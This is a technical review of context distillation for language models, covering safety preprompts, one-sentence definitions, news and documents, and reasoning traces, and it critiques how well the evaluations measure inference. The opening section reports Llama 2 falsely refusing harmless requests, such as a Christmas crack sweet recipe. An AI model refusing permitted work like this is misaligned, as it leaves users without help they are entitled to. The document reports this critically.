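*Llama 2* reports that distilling the preprompt on ordinary, helpful requests produced more false refusals, so the team used only adversarial requests. For these, it used the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original. That rule kept the large gains on bad answers and limited the damage to good ones. But a safety score is a poor guide to usefulness. In one of the paper's examples, an informative answer about how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness but only 0.21 for safety. The rule would replace that answer with a vague one if the vague one scored higher for safety.

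Some of the model's refusals look more like responses to particular words than conclusions about safety. It refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of sweet, on the grounds that crack is a dangerous and illegal drug. It wrongly refused between 15% and 27% of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look alarming, and it refused more of them as the share of safety data in training grew. These figures reflect safety training as a whole, so they don't measure how much context distillation contributed.

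The published safety evaluations don't isolate the effect of distillation either. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta ran them with a safety prompt in place, and that this prompt made the distilled model safer. If distillation had trained the full effect of such prompts into the weights, adding one back should have made little difference.

Ye and colleagues have since distilled a medical and a safety system prompt into models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and found that training on the student's own text worked better than the older method. They measured this partly on 500 held-out questions for each prompt, drawn from the same datasets as the training questions. A student can do well on those by applying the prompt to a kind of question it was trained on.

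## Distilling a definition through sampled continuations

General text teaches a student almost nothing about a single new fact, so distilling a fact requires text about it. In 2023, Padmanabhan and colleagues had a language model write such text and used it for the first direct test of whether distillation teaches a student what follows from a fact as well as the fact itself. Their experiments are small by today's standards. The students had between 1.3 and 7 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions, and each new fact was a one-sentence definition.

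The same five researchers had just published *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models on definitions of new things and tested them on Wikipedia sentences with missing words. The results were discouraging. When the missing words appeared in the definition, fine-tuning cut the perplexity of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, from 21.1 to 12.1. On a larger set of sentences, where the missing words seldom appeared in the definition, perplexity fell only from 38.8 to 36.8. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5 on that same set, so the model could use the information when given it directly.

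### Writing the continuations and choosing where the loss starts

ChatGPT was new to the models of the time, and Padmanabhan and colleagues use it to illustrate their method. The definition is "ChatGPT is an AI chatbot by OpenAI." Training then takes three steps:

1. A generator model receives the definition and writes five continuations of up to 40 tokens each, such as "ChatGPT can respond to natural language questions." The generator is either GPT-3.5, a much larger model, or the very model that is to change.
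2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, processes the definition followed by a continuation. The student processes the continuation alone.
3. At every token after the name "ChatGPT", the training compares the two models' probabilities. It averages the KL divergences and adjusts the student's weights to reduce them, usually going over each continuation five times.

If a continuation didn't mention the new thing, the team put its name at the front. They also halved both models' raw scores before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distributions, so the student learns more from words to which the teacher gives a low but not negligible probability. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

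The loss excludes tokens before the name because the student's context doesn't yet show what the sentence is about. Suppose a continuation of the Alder Bridge notice reads "Drivers going to the hospital should avoid Alder Bridge." With the notice in its prompt, the teacher may well give "avoid" a high probability after "should". The student's context has only "Drivers going to the hospital should", so matching the teacher there would train it to warn drivers going to any hospital. Once the name has appeared, the student can learn to associate the warning with that bridge.

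Small generators made a lot of mistakes. Given the definition of NewJeans, a South Korean girl group that debuted in 2022, GPT-Neo wrote that the group had debuted in November 2007. Fine-tuning on that sentence would raise the probability of "2007". Distillation should barely raise it, because the definition doesn't mention a year, so the teacher is unlikely to give "2007" a much higher probability than the student does. A false sentence can therefore still be useful for training.

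### Entity Inferences and the answers a model could copy

The easier of the two tests, Entity Inferences, has 170 multiple-choice questions about 85 television series, natural disasters and invented people. One definition describes *Dracula* as a drama horror serial, and the model completes "Dracula makes me feel" by choosing from words including "scared", "athletic" and "brave". The definition doesn't mention fear, so the model has to infer "scared".

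To measure specificity, the team tested each updated model on similar questions about the other entities. The table gives GPT-Neo's results on this test and on the harder one, ECBD 2022, where lower numbers are better.

| Method | Entity Inferences: accuracy (%) | Accuracy on other entities (%) | ECBD 2022: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1 | 34.1 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 18.3 | 28.5 |
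| Fine-tuning on the definition and GPT-3.5's continuations | 66.5 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Distillation with GPT-Neo's own continuations | 61.8 | 32.6 | 26.0 |
| Distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9 | 32.5 | 25.3 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 34.1 | 21.9 |

The model distilled with GPT-3.5's continuations answered 14 more questions correctly than the model fine-tuned on the definition. Fine-tuning also nearly halved accuracy on the other entities, as if training the model that *Dracula* is frightening had led it to treat every series as frightening. Distillation reduced that accuracy much less.

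Distillation even beat the prompt by ten questions, but this may have little to do with inference. GPT-3.5's training data ran to June 2021, and many of the series and disasters date from 2020 and 2021, so its continuations could include facts that weren't in the definitions. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest this explanation. When GPT-Neo generated its own continuations, the lead shrank to three questions. With GPT2-XL, a model of similar size, distillation on its own continuations scored 58.2%, below both fine-tuning on the definition (62.9%) and the prompt (64.1%).

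A bigger problem is that 92 of the 170 answers appear in the definitions. For example, one definition says that Cyclone Niran had severe effects on "extreme Northeastern Australia", and the question asks where the cyclone left widespread damage. The published scores don't separate such questions from ones like the *Dracula* example. The distilled student got 112 questions right. If it did no better than the original model on the 78 questions whose answers it couldn't copy, it would have gotten about 27 of them right, and could still have reached 112 by answering 85 of the other 92 correctly.

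Later work by two members of the team shows how misleading a combined score can be. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained a small Llama model on the text of individual facts. Its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions whose answers appeared in the fact, but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on questions whose answers didn't. With the fact in the prompt, the model scored 22.4% on the second group. They used ordinary training rather than distillation, so a distilled student might do better on that group. Entity Inferences results can't show whether it does unless they are split the same way.

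### Predicting Wikipedia sentences about new things

Copying is much less of a problem with ECBD (Entity Cloze By Date), because the answer appears in the definition for only 29 of the 1,000 items in the 2022 version. Each item is a sentence with a few words missing, taken from the Wikipedia article about something that originated in 2022. The definition is the article's first sentence. One definition describes PitchCom as a wireless system that lets baseball players request pitches without visible signals. The test sentence mentions an extension tube that put something closer to the player's ear, and the missing word is "sound". A model can work out from the definition that a system without visible signals probably uses audible ones.

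GPT-Neo's perplexity on the missing words fell by 5.7 with distillation and by 9.1 with the definition in the prompt, so distillation recovered about 63% of the prompt's benefit. When GPT-Neo generated the continuations instead of GPT-3.5, distillation recovered 55%. The stronger generator helped a little but wasn't essential, so most of the gain couldn't have come from GPT-3.5's knowledge.

LLaMA-2-7B, the largest model in the experiments, started with a perplexity of 8.6. Its perplexities aren't comparable with GPT-Neo's because the two models divide text into tokens differently. Fine-tuning on the definition raised perplexity slightly, to 9.0. Distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations lowered it to 7.8 and the prompt lowered it to 7.2, so distillation recovered about 57% of the prompt's benefit. But the model's training data extended into 2022, so some of the entities may not have been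 new to it.

Fine-tuning on the continuations as well as the definition did slightly better than distillation on Entity Inferences, but on ECBD it was no better than fine-tuning on the definition alone. The ECBD result is weaker evidence than it looks for learning from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, because the team kept the definition in the model's prompt while fine-tuning it on the continuations. The comparison therefore changes both the loss and the prompt, and a model with the definition in its prompt needs to store less of it to predict the continuations. Fine-tuning on the same continuations without the definition in the prompt would have isolated the effect of the loss.

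### Separating the definition from the continuations

A student might improve on ECBD just by adapting to Wikipedia-style sentences. To check this, Padmanabhan and colleagues swapped parts of GPT-Neo's training material.

First, they gave the teacher the definition of a different, randomly chosen entity and kept the correct continuations. Perplexity rose by 2.6 instead of falling by 5.7, so exposure to suitable sentences was not enough to lower it, and distilling the wrong definition made the student worse.

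They then kept the correct definition but used continuations written about ten other entities, and perplexity fell by 2.1. Those continuations didn't contain the right name, so the student had no name to attach the definition to. Only this version of the four raised perplexity on unrelated entities, by 0.5, which fits the reason for ignoring tokens before the name.

Putting the correct name in front of each unrelated continuation increased the gain to 4.3, three quarters of the gain with everything correct. The student can learn from these mismatched texts because it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, not the text itself. After "NewJeans", a teacher with the definition gives high probability to words about a girl group, even if the sentence then describes a graphics chip. The result suggests that the student learns the definition from these probabilities and doesn't just memorize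 the sampled sentences.

Perplexity on the definition itself supports the same conclusion. Distillation lowered it considerably although the student never trained on that sentence, perhaps partly because the continuations share many of its words. Fine-tuning made the definition almost perfectly predictable within ten updates, but further updates didn't improve the model's predictions of the test sentences. With distillation, predictions of both the definition and the test sentences kept improving. The fine-tuned model had learned to restate the definition but had gained little that it could use elsewhere.

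What the teacher passes on is a mixture of copying and inference. The team measured how much the definition raised GPT-Neo's probability for each token in GPT-3.5's continuations. Words copied from the definition usually moved most, and many of the others hardly moved. But "Dhaka" became much more likely given a definition that mentions Bangladesh, although the city's name isn't in it. "Features" also became more likely because its meaning is related to the definition, while "asset" stayed about the same. (This isn't the KL divergence that the training uses, but it shows where that divergence is likely to be large.)

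The Dhaka example shows how an implication can enter the student's weights, and why it is hard to tell whether the teacher or the student made the inference. The teacher connected Bangladesh with Dhaka, so a student that later supplies "Dhaka" in a test sentence may only be repeating its training. Padmanabhan and colleagues don't report how often the missing words in ECBD also appear in the continuations. The run with unrelated continuations makes repetition an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, since sentences about other entities would rarely contain the right words. But even in that run, the teacher's probabilities could favour "Dhaka" wherever a city's name might come next. The experiments are better evidence that distillation transfers the teacher's inferences than that the student makes new ones.

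### More continuations, many entities and false facts

Varied continuations worked better than repeated ones. With the number of updates fixed at ten, training ten times on one continuation gave a perplexity of 25.3, while training once on each of ten different continuations gave 23.5. Two different continuations gave most of the improvement, and using more than five added little. This would be expected if a student can partly reduce the loss by learning the wording of a particular sentence, which is harder when the sentences differ.

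The method also handled up to 150 definitions at once. The team mixed the continuations for all the entities and trained one student on them. The student did better than MEMIT, a successor to ROME designed to insert many facts together. MEMIT raised perplexity once there were more than 25 entities. The student's predictions about unrelated entities got worse with GPT-Neo but not with GPT2-XL. Each test sentence concerned a single new entity, so this experiment doesn't show whether a student can draw a conclusion by combining two definitions.

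Distillation did worse on CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome". On a sample of 150, the distilled GPT2-XL rated the false answer as more likely than the true one 79.3% of the time, and 68.0% of the time when the question was reworded. The figures for ROME were 100% and 95.3%. Distillation damaged neighbouring facts less than ROME did. The test for this damage puts the false statement before a question about something else, such as the location of the Louvre. The distilled model rated the true answer as more likely 22.8% of the time, compared with 13.8% for ROME and 53.7% for the original model. Fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change had the best overall score.

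Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that blatantly false statements are more disruptive than true ones about new things. A prompt might also do little to change a belief the teacher already holds, leaving the student less to learn. They give no score for the original model with the false statement in its prompt, so we can't tell whether the problem lies in the teacher or the distillation. The weakness matters for ordinary updates too, because telling a model that Alder Bridge has closed contradicts its existing knowledge, whereas a definition of NewJeans only adds to it. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, used the method as a baseline for their own method for whole documents and found its gains in new knowledge inconsistent.

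### What lower perplexity on a Wikipedia sentence measures

The best evidence for propagation in these experiments is the fall in perplexity on ECBD, so it matters whether predicting the missing words requires knowledge of the entity. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Entity Cloze By Date*, built the dataset by removing noun phrases and random runs of one to five words that come soon after an entity's name. They found that replacing the name with "the entity" raised the median perplexity by 32.2%, so the missing words depend on what the sentence is about. They add that this doesn't conclusively prove that a model needs to know about the entity, because the replacement also changes the style of the sentence.

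Few of the items depend on their definitions as clearly as the one about PitchCom. In another, the fire service lists the cause of a wildfire as under "investigation", which a reader could guess without knowing anything about that fire. In a third, users of Google Wallet must add some items through "the respective retailer's app", which doesn't follow from the definition of Google Wallet as a digital wallet platform. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) object in *Propagation and Pitfalls* that the ECBD sentences have only a "non-deterministic connection to the edited knowledge".

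Comparing the student with the prompted model deals with part of this objection. If the definition doesn't help with an item, neither model should gain from it, so the 63% figure largely reflects items where the definition helps. But a definition can help without supporting an inference. Knowing that NewJeans is a girl group makes words about music more likely throughout an article, and every such word lowers perplexity a little, even if the model couldn't answer a question about the group.

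Two results suggest that this happens. Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the test with famous subjects such as SpaceX and Eminem, which should already have been covered in GPT-Neo's training data. Putting the definition in the prompt still lowered perplexity from 37.0 to 31.7, and distillation lowered it to 34.5. Because these definitions contain little new information, much of the gain probably came from making the topic clearer or helping the model retrieve what it had already learned. The second result is from the 2022 paper, which also measured how often the correct words were among the top ten predictions of T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text. For entities from 2020 and 2021, putting the definition in the prompt cut T5's perplexity by 30%, from 19.4 to 13.6, but the share of items with the correct words in the top ten rose only from 20.8% to 24.8% for 2020 and from 23.0% to 26.1%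 for 2021.

A model can also have low perplexity on a text and still fail to use the information in it. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, trained two models on invented news, such as a report that the Edinburgh International Science Festival had given up all private sponsorship. The models' perplexity on the articles was no lower when they answered a question correctly than when they got it wrong. On questions that didn't name the subject, such as one asking which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, at most 3% of answers reflected the news. This isn't direct evidence against distillation, because the models learned by ordinary next-token training and their perplexity was measured on the training articles, whereas ECBD uses sentences that the student hasn't trained on. But a distilled student could similarly become much better at predicting articles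 about Alder Bridge and still tell a passenger to wait for Bus 12.

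## Distilling news and documents

A news report or longer document gives a developer more choice of training text than a one-sentence definition does. The student can train on the document's own sentences, rewordings of them, paragraphs about the document's consequences, or questions and answers about it. Researchers tried all four between 2024 and 2026, and the choice made a large difference to test scores. Its effect on the student's ability to draw inferences is less clear, because many of the tests cover facts that the documents state.

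### Invented news and what follows from it

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested most directly whether a model learns the consequences of information. They wrote 75 invented news items, 15 each on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and current events, with five multiple-choice questions per item. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The answer, (3 + 4) × 4 = 28, does not appear in the news item. Two of the wrong options, 7 and 12, are what a model would get by only adding or only multiplying the two numbers.

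The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. With an item in the prompt, models with at least 3 billion weights answered its questions well, but the two smallest did poorly. Plain fine-tuning taught the models to recite an item when a user asked about its topic. After this training, the larger models did much worse on the questions than they had with the item in the prompt.

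Park and colleagues then had each model write richer training text with the item in its prompt. They compared three kinds:

- Paraphrases restate the item in other words.
- Implications are paragraphs about what the item might lead to. After each paragraph, the prompt asks for different consequences.
- Self-questioning takes two conversations. In one, the model writes questions to test whether someone knows the news. In the other, it answers them with the item in its prompt, reasoning step by step and writing as if it had known the news all along.

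Park and colleagues collected 1,024 training conversations of each kind per item and trained each student on all 15 items in a domain together. They used the ordinary loss for sampled text instead of a KL divergence, so they describe the method as a simplified version of context distillation.

Self-questioning consistently worked better than implications or paraphrases. For the larger models, it almost reached the in-context score in mathematics and coding, but it helped less with discoveries, records and events. In the training curves for the model with 14 billion weights, implications also clearly improved scores, while paraphrases hardly improved them. Scores after training rose with model size, and the smallest models often scored best before any training.

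Samples of the training text suggest why the questions worked so well in mathematics. One item defines the "sumgit transform" of a function f as g(n) = log(f(1) + … + f(n)). A model's paragraph on the implications listed possible uses in signal processing, epidemiology and finance without calculating anything. One of the self-written questions asked what follows if g is constant, and the answer worked out that f must be zero beyond some initial point. A test question asks for g(n) when every f(k) is 1, which takes the same sort of calculation. (A student that had trained on paraphrases forgot the logarithm and got n instead of log n.)

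So the students did best where the training probably included questions much like those in the test. Among 1,024 conversations about addiplication, some presumably asked for the addiplication of two particular numbers. A student that then answers 28 for 3 and 4 is applying the formula to new numbers rather than repeating an answer, but it is using the formula in a way that training questions had already suggested. The consequences of a political event are more varied, so training questions are less likely to cover the ones in the test, which may be one reason the scores for events were lower.

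The students also wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, so a student could write down the formula first and then use it as though it had been in the prompt.

The comparison may overstate the advantage of self-questioning. By the end of training, the accuracy of students trained by plain fine-tuning had almost always dropped to zero. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so those students had probably stopped answering in the required form. Park and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. After training on paraphrases, one student correctly said that astronomers at Caltech had discovered a new planet but didn't name an option, so it presumably got no credit. Of the three kinds of text, only self-questioning gave students practice in reasoning from a question to an answer.

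The student's ability mattered as well as the quality of the text. Park and colleagues trained each model on questions and answers written by each of the others, then tested the students on mathematics and coding. A student did well only if both it and the model that wrote its text were good enough. Training the two smallest models with as much computing power as the 14-billion-weight model got didn't help them catch up.

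### Leaving the news in the training prompt

Park and colleagues also tested keeping the news in the student's prompt. Each training conversation began with the news item and continued with the same paraphrases, implications or questions as before. The students learned almost nothing from any of the three kinds of text, at any model size, an effect Park and colleagues call contextual shadowing.

Their explanation is that a model with the news in its prompt can already predict the answer. Suppose a model gives "28" a probability of 0.1 without the definition of addiplication and 0.95 with it. The slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is the model's probability minus 1, so it is −0.9 without the definition and −0.05 with it. Training on the answer therefore changes the weights far less when the definition is in the prompt. With a KL loss, the weights would not change at all at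 the start of training, because a teacher and student with the same weights and prompts give the same probabilities.

The problem can also arise outside distillation. Scientific papers and textbooks often define a term and use it later. A model that trains on the whole document can predict the later uses from the definition, so it may store little about either. Shadowing may also explain the weak baseline in the experiments with one-sentence definitions, where the definition stayed in the prompt during fine-tuning.

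As a student got better at answering without the news in its prompt, it often got worse at answering with the news there. Park and colleagues call this the curse of overexposure and illustrate it with the 7-billion-weight model on current events. It appeared in most runs, whatever the training text, and often went away if training continued for long enough. They suspect that heavy training on an item harms the model's ability to use its prompt, but their experiments don't identify the cause. The in-context score that distillation is compared with should therefore come from the model before training, because the trained student's score could be too low and make distillation look better than it is.

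### Training on the document's own sentences

If an earlier sentence stops a model from learning a later one, a developer can remove the earlier sentence from the student's prompt but keep it in the teacher's. Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), which Padmanabhan and colleagues published in February 2026, does this with whole documents and does not require questions.

For each document, DiSC picks about five sentences, always including the last. The teacher processes each chosen sentence with all the text before it, and the student processes the sentence alone. Training reduces the KL divergence between their predictions. Suppose a report reads: "Alder Bridge closed on 3 March. Drivers must use the next crossing upstream. Bus 12 will stop short of the river." After "Bus 12 will", the teacher gives a high probability to words about disruption because of the first two sentences, and the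 student learns to do the same without them. Neither model has to generate text, so the method takes little compute.

But the journalist then chooses the distillation inputs, so if the report doesn't mention buses, no training input does either. Sentences taken out of a report can also lose what they refer to. "It will not reopen this year" would teach the student to expect "reopen" after "It will not", although nothing in its prompt refers to a bridge. The 2023 method for definitions avoided this by computing the loss only on the text after the name, whereas DiSC compares the models over the whole sentence. How much harm this does is unclear.

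Padmanabhan and colleagues trained four models on 5,000 of Li and Goyal's invented news articles, which contradict what the models had already learned, and tested them on 500 questions with four options each. They tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each weight update, for each method. They then compared the methods at the settings that taught a model the most news while lowering its scores on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding by no more than about five points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

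| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the articles | 2023 distillation method | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

Three of the models started below the 25% that guessing would give, probably because the outdated facts among the options attracted them.

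Without the limit on forgetting, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's news score to 40.9%, but cut its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5% and its instruction-following score from 80.7% to 65.8%. The DiSC student in the table scored 44.3% in mathematics and 77.7% in instruction following. Fine-tuning did the most damage to skills that the models had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its state before post-training.

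DiSC's advantage here is in recall. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain that the questions test memorization, in particular whether a model prefers the recent fact to the outdated one. In all four cases, the DiSC students still got more than half the questions wrong. The second test, on biomedical documents, also measures recall, with expert-written questions about facts such as the number of selenoproteins the human genome encodes. DiSC raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on this test from 70.2% to 81.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 77.4%. Neither test resembles Li and Goyal's question about which events Baillie Gifford still sponsors, which requires an inference from the news.

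### Trivia questions and the teacher's probabilities

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, got much closer to the in-context score, again mostly on recall. They used about 200 passages from each of four sources: Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and Reddit. The model being trained wrote its own training questions, about 150 per passage. It was prompted to write "challenging trivia questions" that make sense to someone without the passage. The test had 1,000 other questions for each source, and every answer was a phrase from a passage.

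The model also wrote the answers, at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, so some answers contained mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the student these mistakes, but distillation with a KL loss can still use the answers, just as it could use the false sentence about NewJeans. If an answer begins with a wrong word, the teacher's probabilities for the next word still depend on the passage, so the student can learn how to recover. On Reddit questions, raising the temperature lowered ordinary fine-tuning's score from 69.8% to 64.1%, while distillation's score went from 79.0% to 79.5%.

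The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training and prompt | Amazon | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, question only | 22.1 | 61.2 | 38.2 | 20.8 |
| Training on the passages | 39.5 | 63.1 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuning on sampled answers | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Distillation with the teacher's probabilities | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
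| No training, seven retrieved passages in the prompt | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| No training, correct passage in the prompt | 94.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 84.3 |

The last row is the closest to an in-context score. By that measure, training on the passages recovered 5% to 24% of the benefit of having the right passage in the prompt. Fine-tuning on sampled answers recovered 74% to 82%, and distillation recovered 88% to 92%. So most of the improvement came from training on questions and answers instead of the passages, and the teacher's probabilities added less.

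Those probabilities did greatly reduce the amount of training text needed. On the *New York Times* passages, distillation scored 83.0% with five training questions per test question, 93.0% with 20 and 96.8% with 200. Fine-tuning on sampled answers needed 200 to reach 93.3%. This agrees with what Charakorn and colleagues found on SQuAD. Using a larger teacher, Llama-3-70B, to write the answers and supply the probabilities lowered scores on three of the four sources. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that the student's training then goes toward imitating the larger model's style.

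The model lost some of its general knowledge during distillation. Its average score on six subjects in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Kujanpää and colleagues then mixed in unrelated instructions and trained the student to match the original model on them. This raised the average to 37.2% and changed the scores on the new passages by at most 1.2 points. Unlike Park and colleagues' students, theirs generally used text in the prompt better after training than before. With retrieved passages, the distilled model scored 88.5% on the Amazon questions and the original model scored 86.3%.

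A student could also learn to match the teacher's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for every token. *Deep Context Distillation* (2025) trains on hidden states as well as outputs. In principle this could help with implications, because a loss on intermediate steps might distinguish the three toy students described earlier, which gave the same answer to the route question for different reasons. But the loss would still cover only the training inputs. The teacher's hidden states may also reflect the mere presence of a notice in its prompt, which is of no use to the student. Kujanpää and colleagues briefly tried adding activations from the middle layers to their loss, but decided that using the output probabilities alone was simpler and efficient enough.

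They also ran one test that requires more than recall, HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two passages. The model wrote training questions about each passage separately, so the student got no practice in combining facts across passages. Even so, distillation raised Llama-3-8B's score from 53.0% to 73.7%. Fine-tuning on sampled answers reached 68.9%, and the untrained model with retrieved passages reached 79.5%.

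This is fairly good evidence that a student can combine facts it learned separately. Kujanpää and colleagues go further, concluding that distillation gives "a deeper assimilation of knowledge rather than superficial recall". But distillation recovered less of the benefit of retrieval here than on recall: 78% on HotpotQA, compared with 95% to 102% on the four sources in the table. A student may also sometimes have needed to learn only one of the two facts, because the untrained model answered more than half the questions correctly and so already knew many of the facts. Combining a new fact with a known one is still the same kind of inference as in the Bus 12 example, which combines a new closure with a known route.

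### Training the teacher on the student's results

In all these experiments the teacher was fixed, so its answers never improved in response to what the student learned from them. Yan and colleagues changed this in November 2026 with RoDeL (Role-Decoupled Learning). Training the teacher works as follows:

1. The teacher, with a document in its prompt, writes four different sets of answers to the same synthetic questions.
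2. Each set trains a separate LoRA adapter by ordinary fine-tuning on the text.
3. The student uses each adapter in turn to answer another question about the document, without the document in its prompt. The overlap between its answer and the reference answer gives the reward for that set, minus a penalty if the teacher left answers unfinished.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write answers like those in the better sets.

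If Rᵢ is the reward for set i, the weight it gets in the last step is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + ε),

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Sets with above-average rewards get a positive weight and the others a negative one, so the teacher isn't rewarded just because a document is easy. The student also gets its own permanent adapter, which reinforcement learning trains to make better use of the document adapters. One version of RoDeL trains teacher and student in alternation, and the other trains them at the same time.

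Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 270 documents from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another test that requires combining passages. They then tested it on new documents. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. In "standard distillation," neither the teacher nor the student was trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | No document | Standard distillation | RoDeL, alternating | RoDeL, simultaneous | Document in the prompt |
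|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| MuSiQue | 0.6 | 7.3 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 7.2 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 65.5 |
| SQuAD | 10.9 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

Standard distillation recovered 68% of the prompt's benefit on SQuAD, where answers are phrases from the text. On three datasets whose questions require several passages, it recovered 68% (2WikiMultihopQA), 53% (HotpotQA) and 22% (MuSiQue), so the need to combine passages does not by itself explain the lower figures. Document length may explain part of the difference. The MuSiQue documents are more than twice as long as those in 2WikiMultihopQA but had only about 28% more synthetic questions, so the training covered them more thinly.

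Unfinished answers may explain more of the improvement on MuSiQue. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and Yan and colleagues cut them off after 1,024 tokens. In training, an unfinished answer got a reward of −2, and a finished one got between 0 and 1. At the start of simultaneous training the student's average reward was −0.86, so at least 43% of its answers were unfinished. By the last round the average was about +0.40, so at most 20% were. The students may therefore have improved partly by learning to finish in time, rather than by using the document better.

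The in-context scores are probably limited in the same way, since the model with the document in its prompt had no reinforcement learning either. On TriviaQA, it did slightly worse with the document (47.6) than without it (48.2). Across the eight tests that RoDeL hadn't trained on, the simultaneous version averaged 47.8, compared with 42.5 for the model with the document in its prompt. A model with the same reinforcement learning and the document in its prompt might score well above 30.6 on MuSiQue, so RoDeL's recovery of 99% of the prompt's benefit there doesn't mean that its students drew nearly every inference the document allows.

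The clearest result shows the effect of the teacher's text. Yan and colleagues gave the original model, without its own permanent adapter, the document adapters produced by the teacher from simultaneous training. The average score on HotpotQA and MuSiQue rose from 23.4 to 40.4. The synthetic questions and the method for training each adapter were the same, so the teacher's answers must have caused the improvement. The answers may have spelled out more of the connections between passages, or they may have been shorter and so taught the student to reason briefly, but the scores don't show which. They also don't show how much the student inferred for itself, because the questions came from whole documents and some may have asked about the same connections as the test.

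### Which questions need an implication

The tests fall roughly into three groups according to where the answer is.

| Test | Where the answer is | What the student must do |
|---|---|---|
| DiSC's news and biomedical questions | In one document | Recall a fact, often in place of an outdated one |
| Questions on the four sources; SQuAD | In one passage | Recall a phrase |
| HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA | In facts from several passages | Combine stated facts |
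| *New News* | Sometimes in the item, sometimes not | Recall, calculate or revise another belief |

*New News* is the only one whose questions are designed to test consequences, but a student can answer some of them just by recalling the news item. One item reports that Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds and is now the fastest man in the world, and the student is asked who the fastest man is. Another reports that an asteroid has closed the South Pole research stations, and the student is asked why they are closed.

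Other questions require a step beyond the item. One item announces a new tallest building, 1,200 metres high, and the question is whether a 1,000-metre tower would be the tallest in the world. After self-questioning, the 14-billion-weight model correctly answered no. In another item, Puerto Rico becomes a state, and the question is which states have two-word names that don't include "New", "North", "South" or "West". The student has to add Puerto Rico to Rhode Island. After plain fine-tuning, the 7-billion-weight model chose a list that included West Virginia and New Hampshire.

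The Puerto Rico question resembles the one about Bus 12 in that its wording mentions neither the island nor statehood. But it is easier because it is multiple-choice and one option names Puerto Rico, so a student that would never have thought of the new state might still recognize it. The published accuracies also average over all the questions in a domain, so they combine the Puerto Rico question with the one about the asteroid. Separate scores for free-form answers would better measure how far the news had propagated.

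## Distilling answers with or without the reasoning behind them

The training answers that worked best in *New News* had their reasoning written out. Teachers often need to write out their reasoning to answer correctly. For example, a teacher with the Alder Bridge notice in its prompt may wrongly say that Bus 12 is running if it has to answer at once, but get it right if it first writes down the bus's route. The developer can then delete the reasoning and train the student on the answer alone, or delete only the notice, so the student learns to write both the reasoning and the answer.

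### Training on the answer alone

Snell and colleagues tried the first design in 2022. Their version of context distillation has a teacher template, which turns a raw input x into a full prompt with instructions and examples, and a student template, which turns the same input into a much shorter prompt. It also has an answer extractor f, which picks the final answer out of everything the teacher writes. If y is the teacher's full output, training maximizes

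E_x E_(y from teacher) [ log p_student( f(y) | T_student(x) ) ],

where T_student is the student template. If f returns all of y, the student learns to reproduce the reasoning too. If f returns only the last line, the student has to get from the question to the answer without writing any steps.

They tested this on addition. They first fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on 500 sums with the working written out in a "scratchpad" before the answer. With the scratchpad, this teacher got 93% of eight-digit additions right. It then worked through new sums of one to eight digits, and the student trained on only the questions and final answers. The student's accuracy without a scratchpad rose from 0% to 94.7%, and it used an eighth as many tokens as the teacher. With the same amount of training data, training on scratchpads first and direct answers afterwards gave 72%, and training on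 both together gave 61%.

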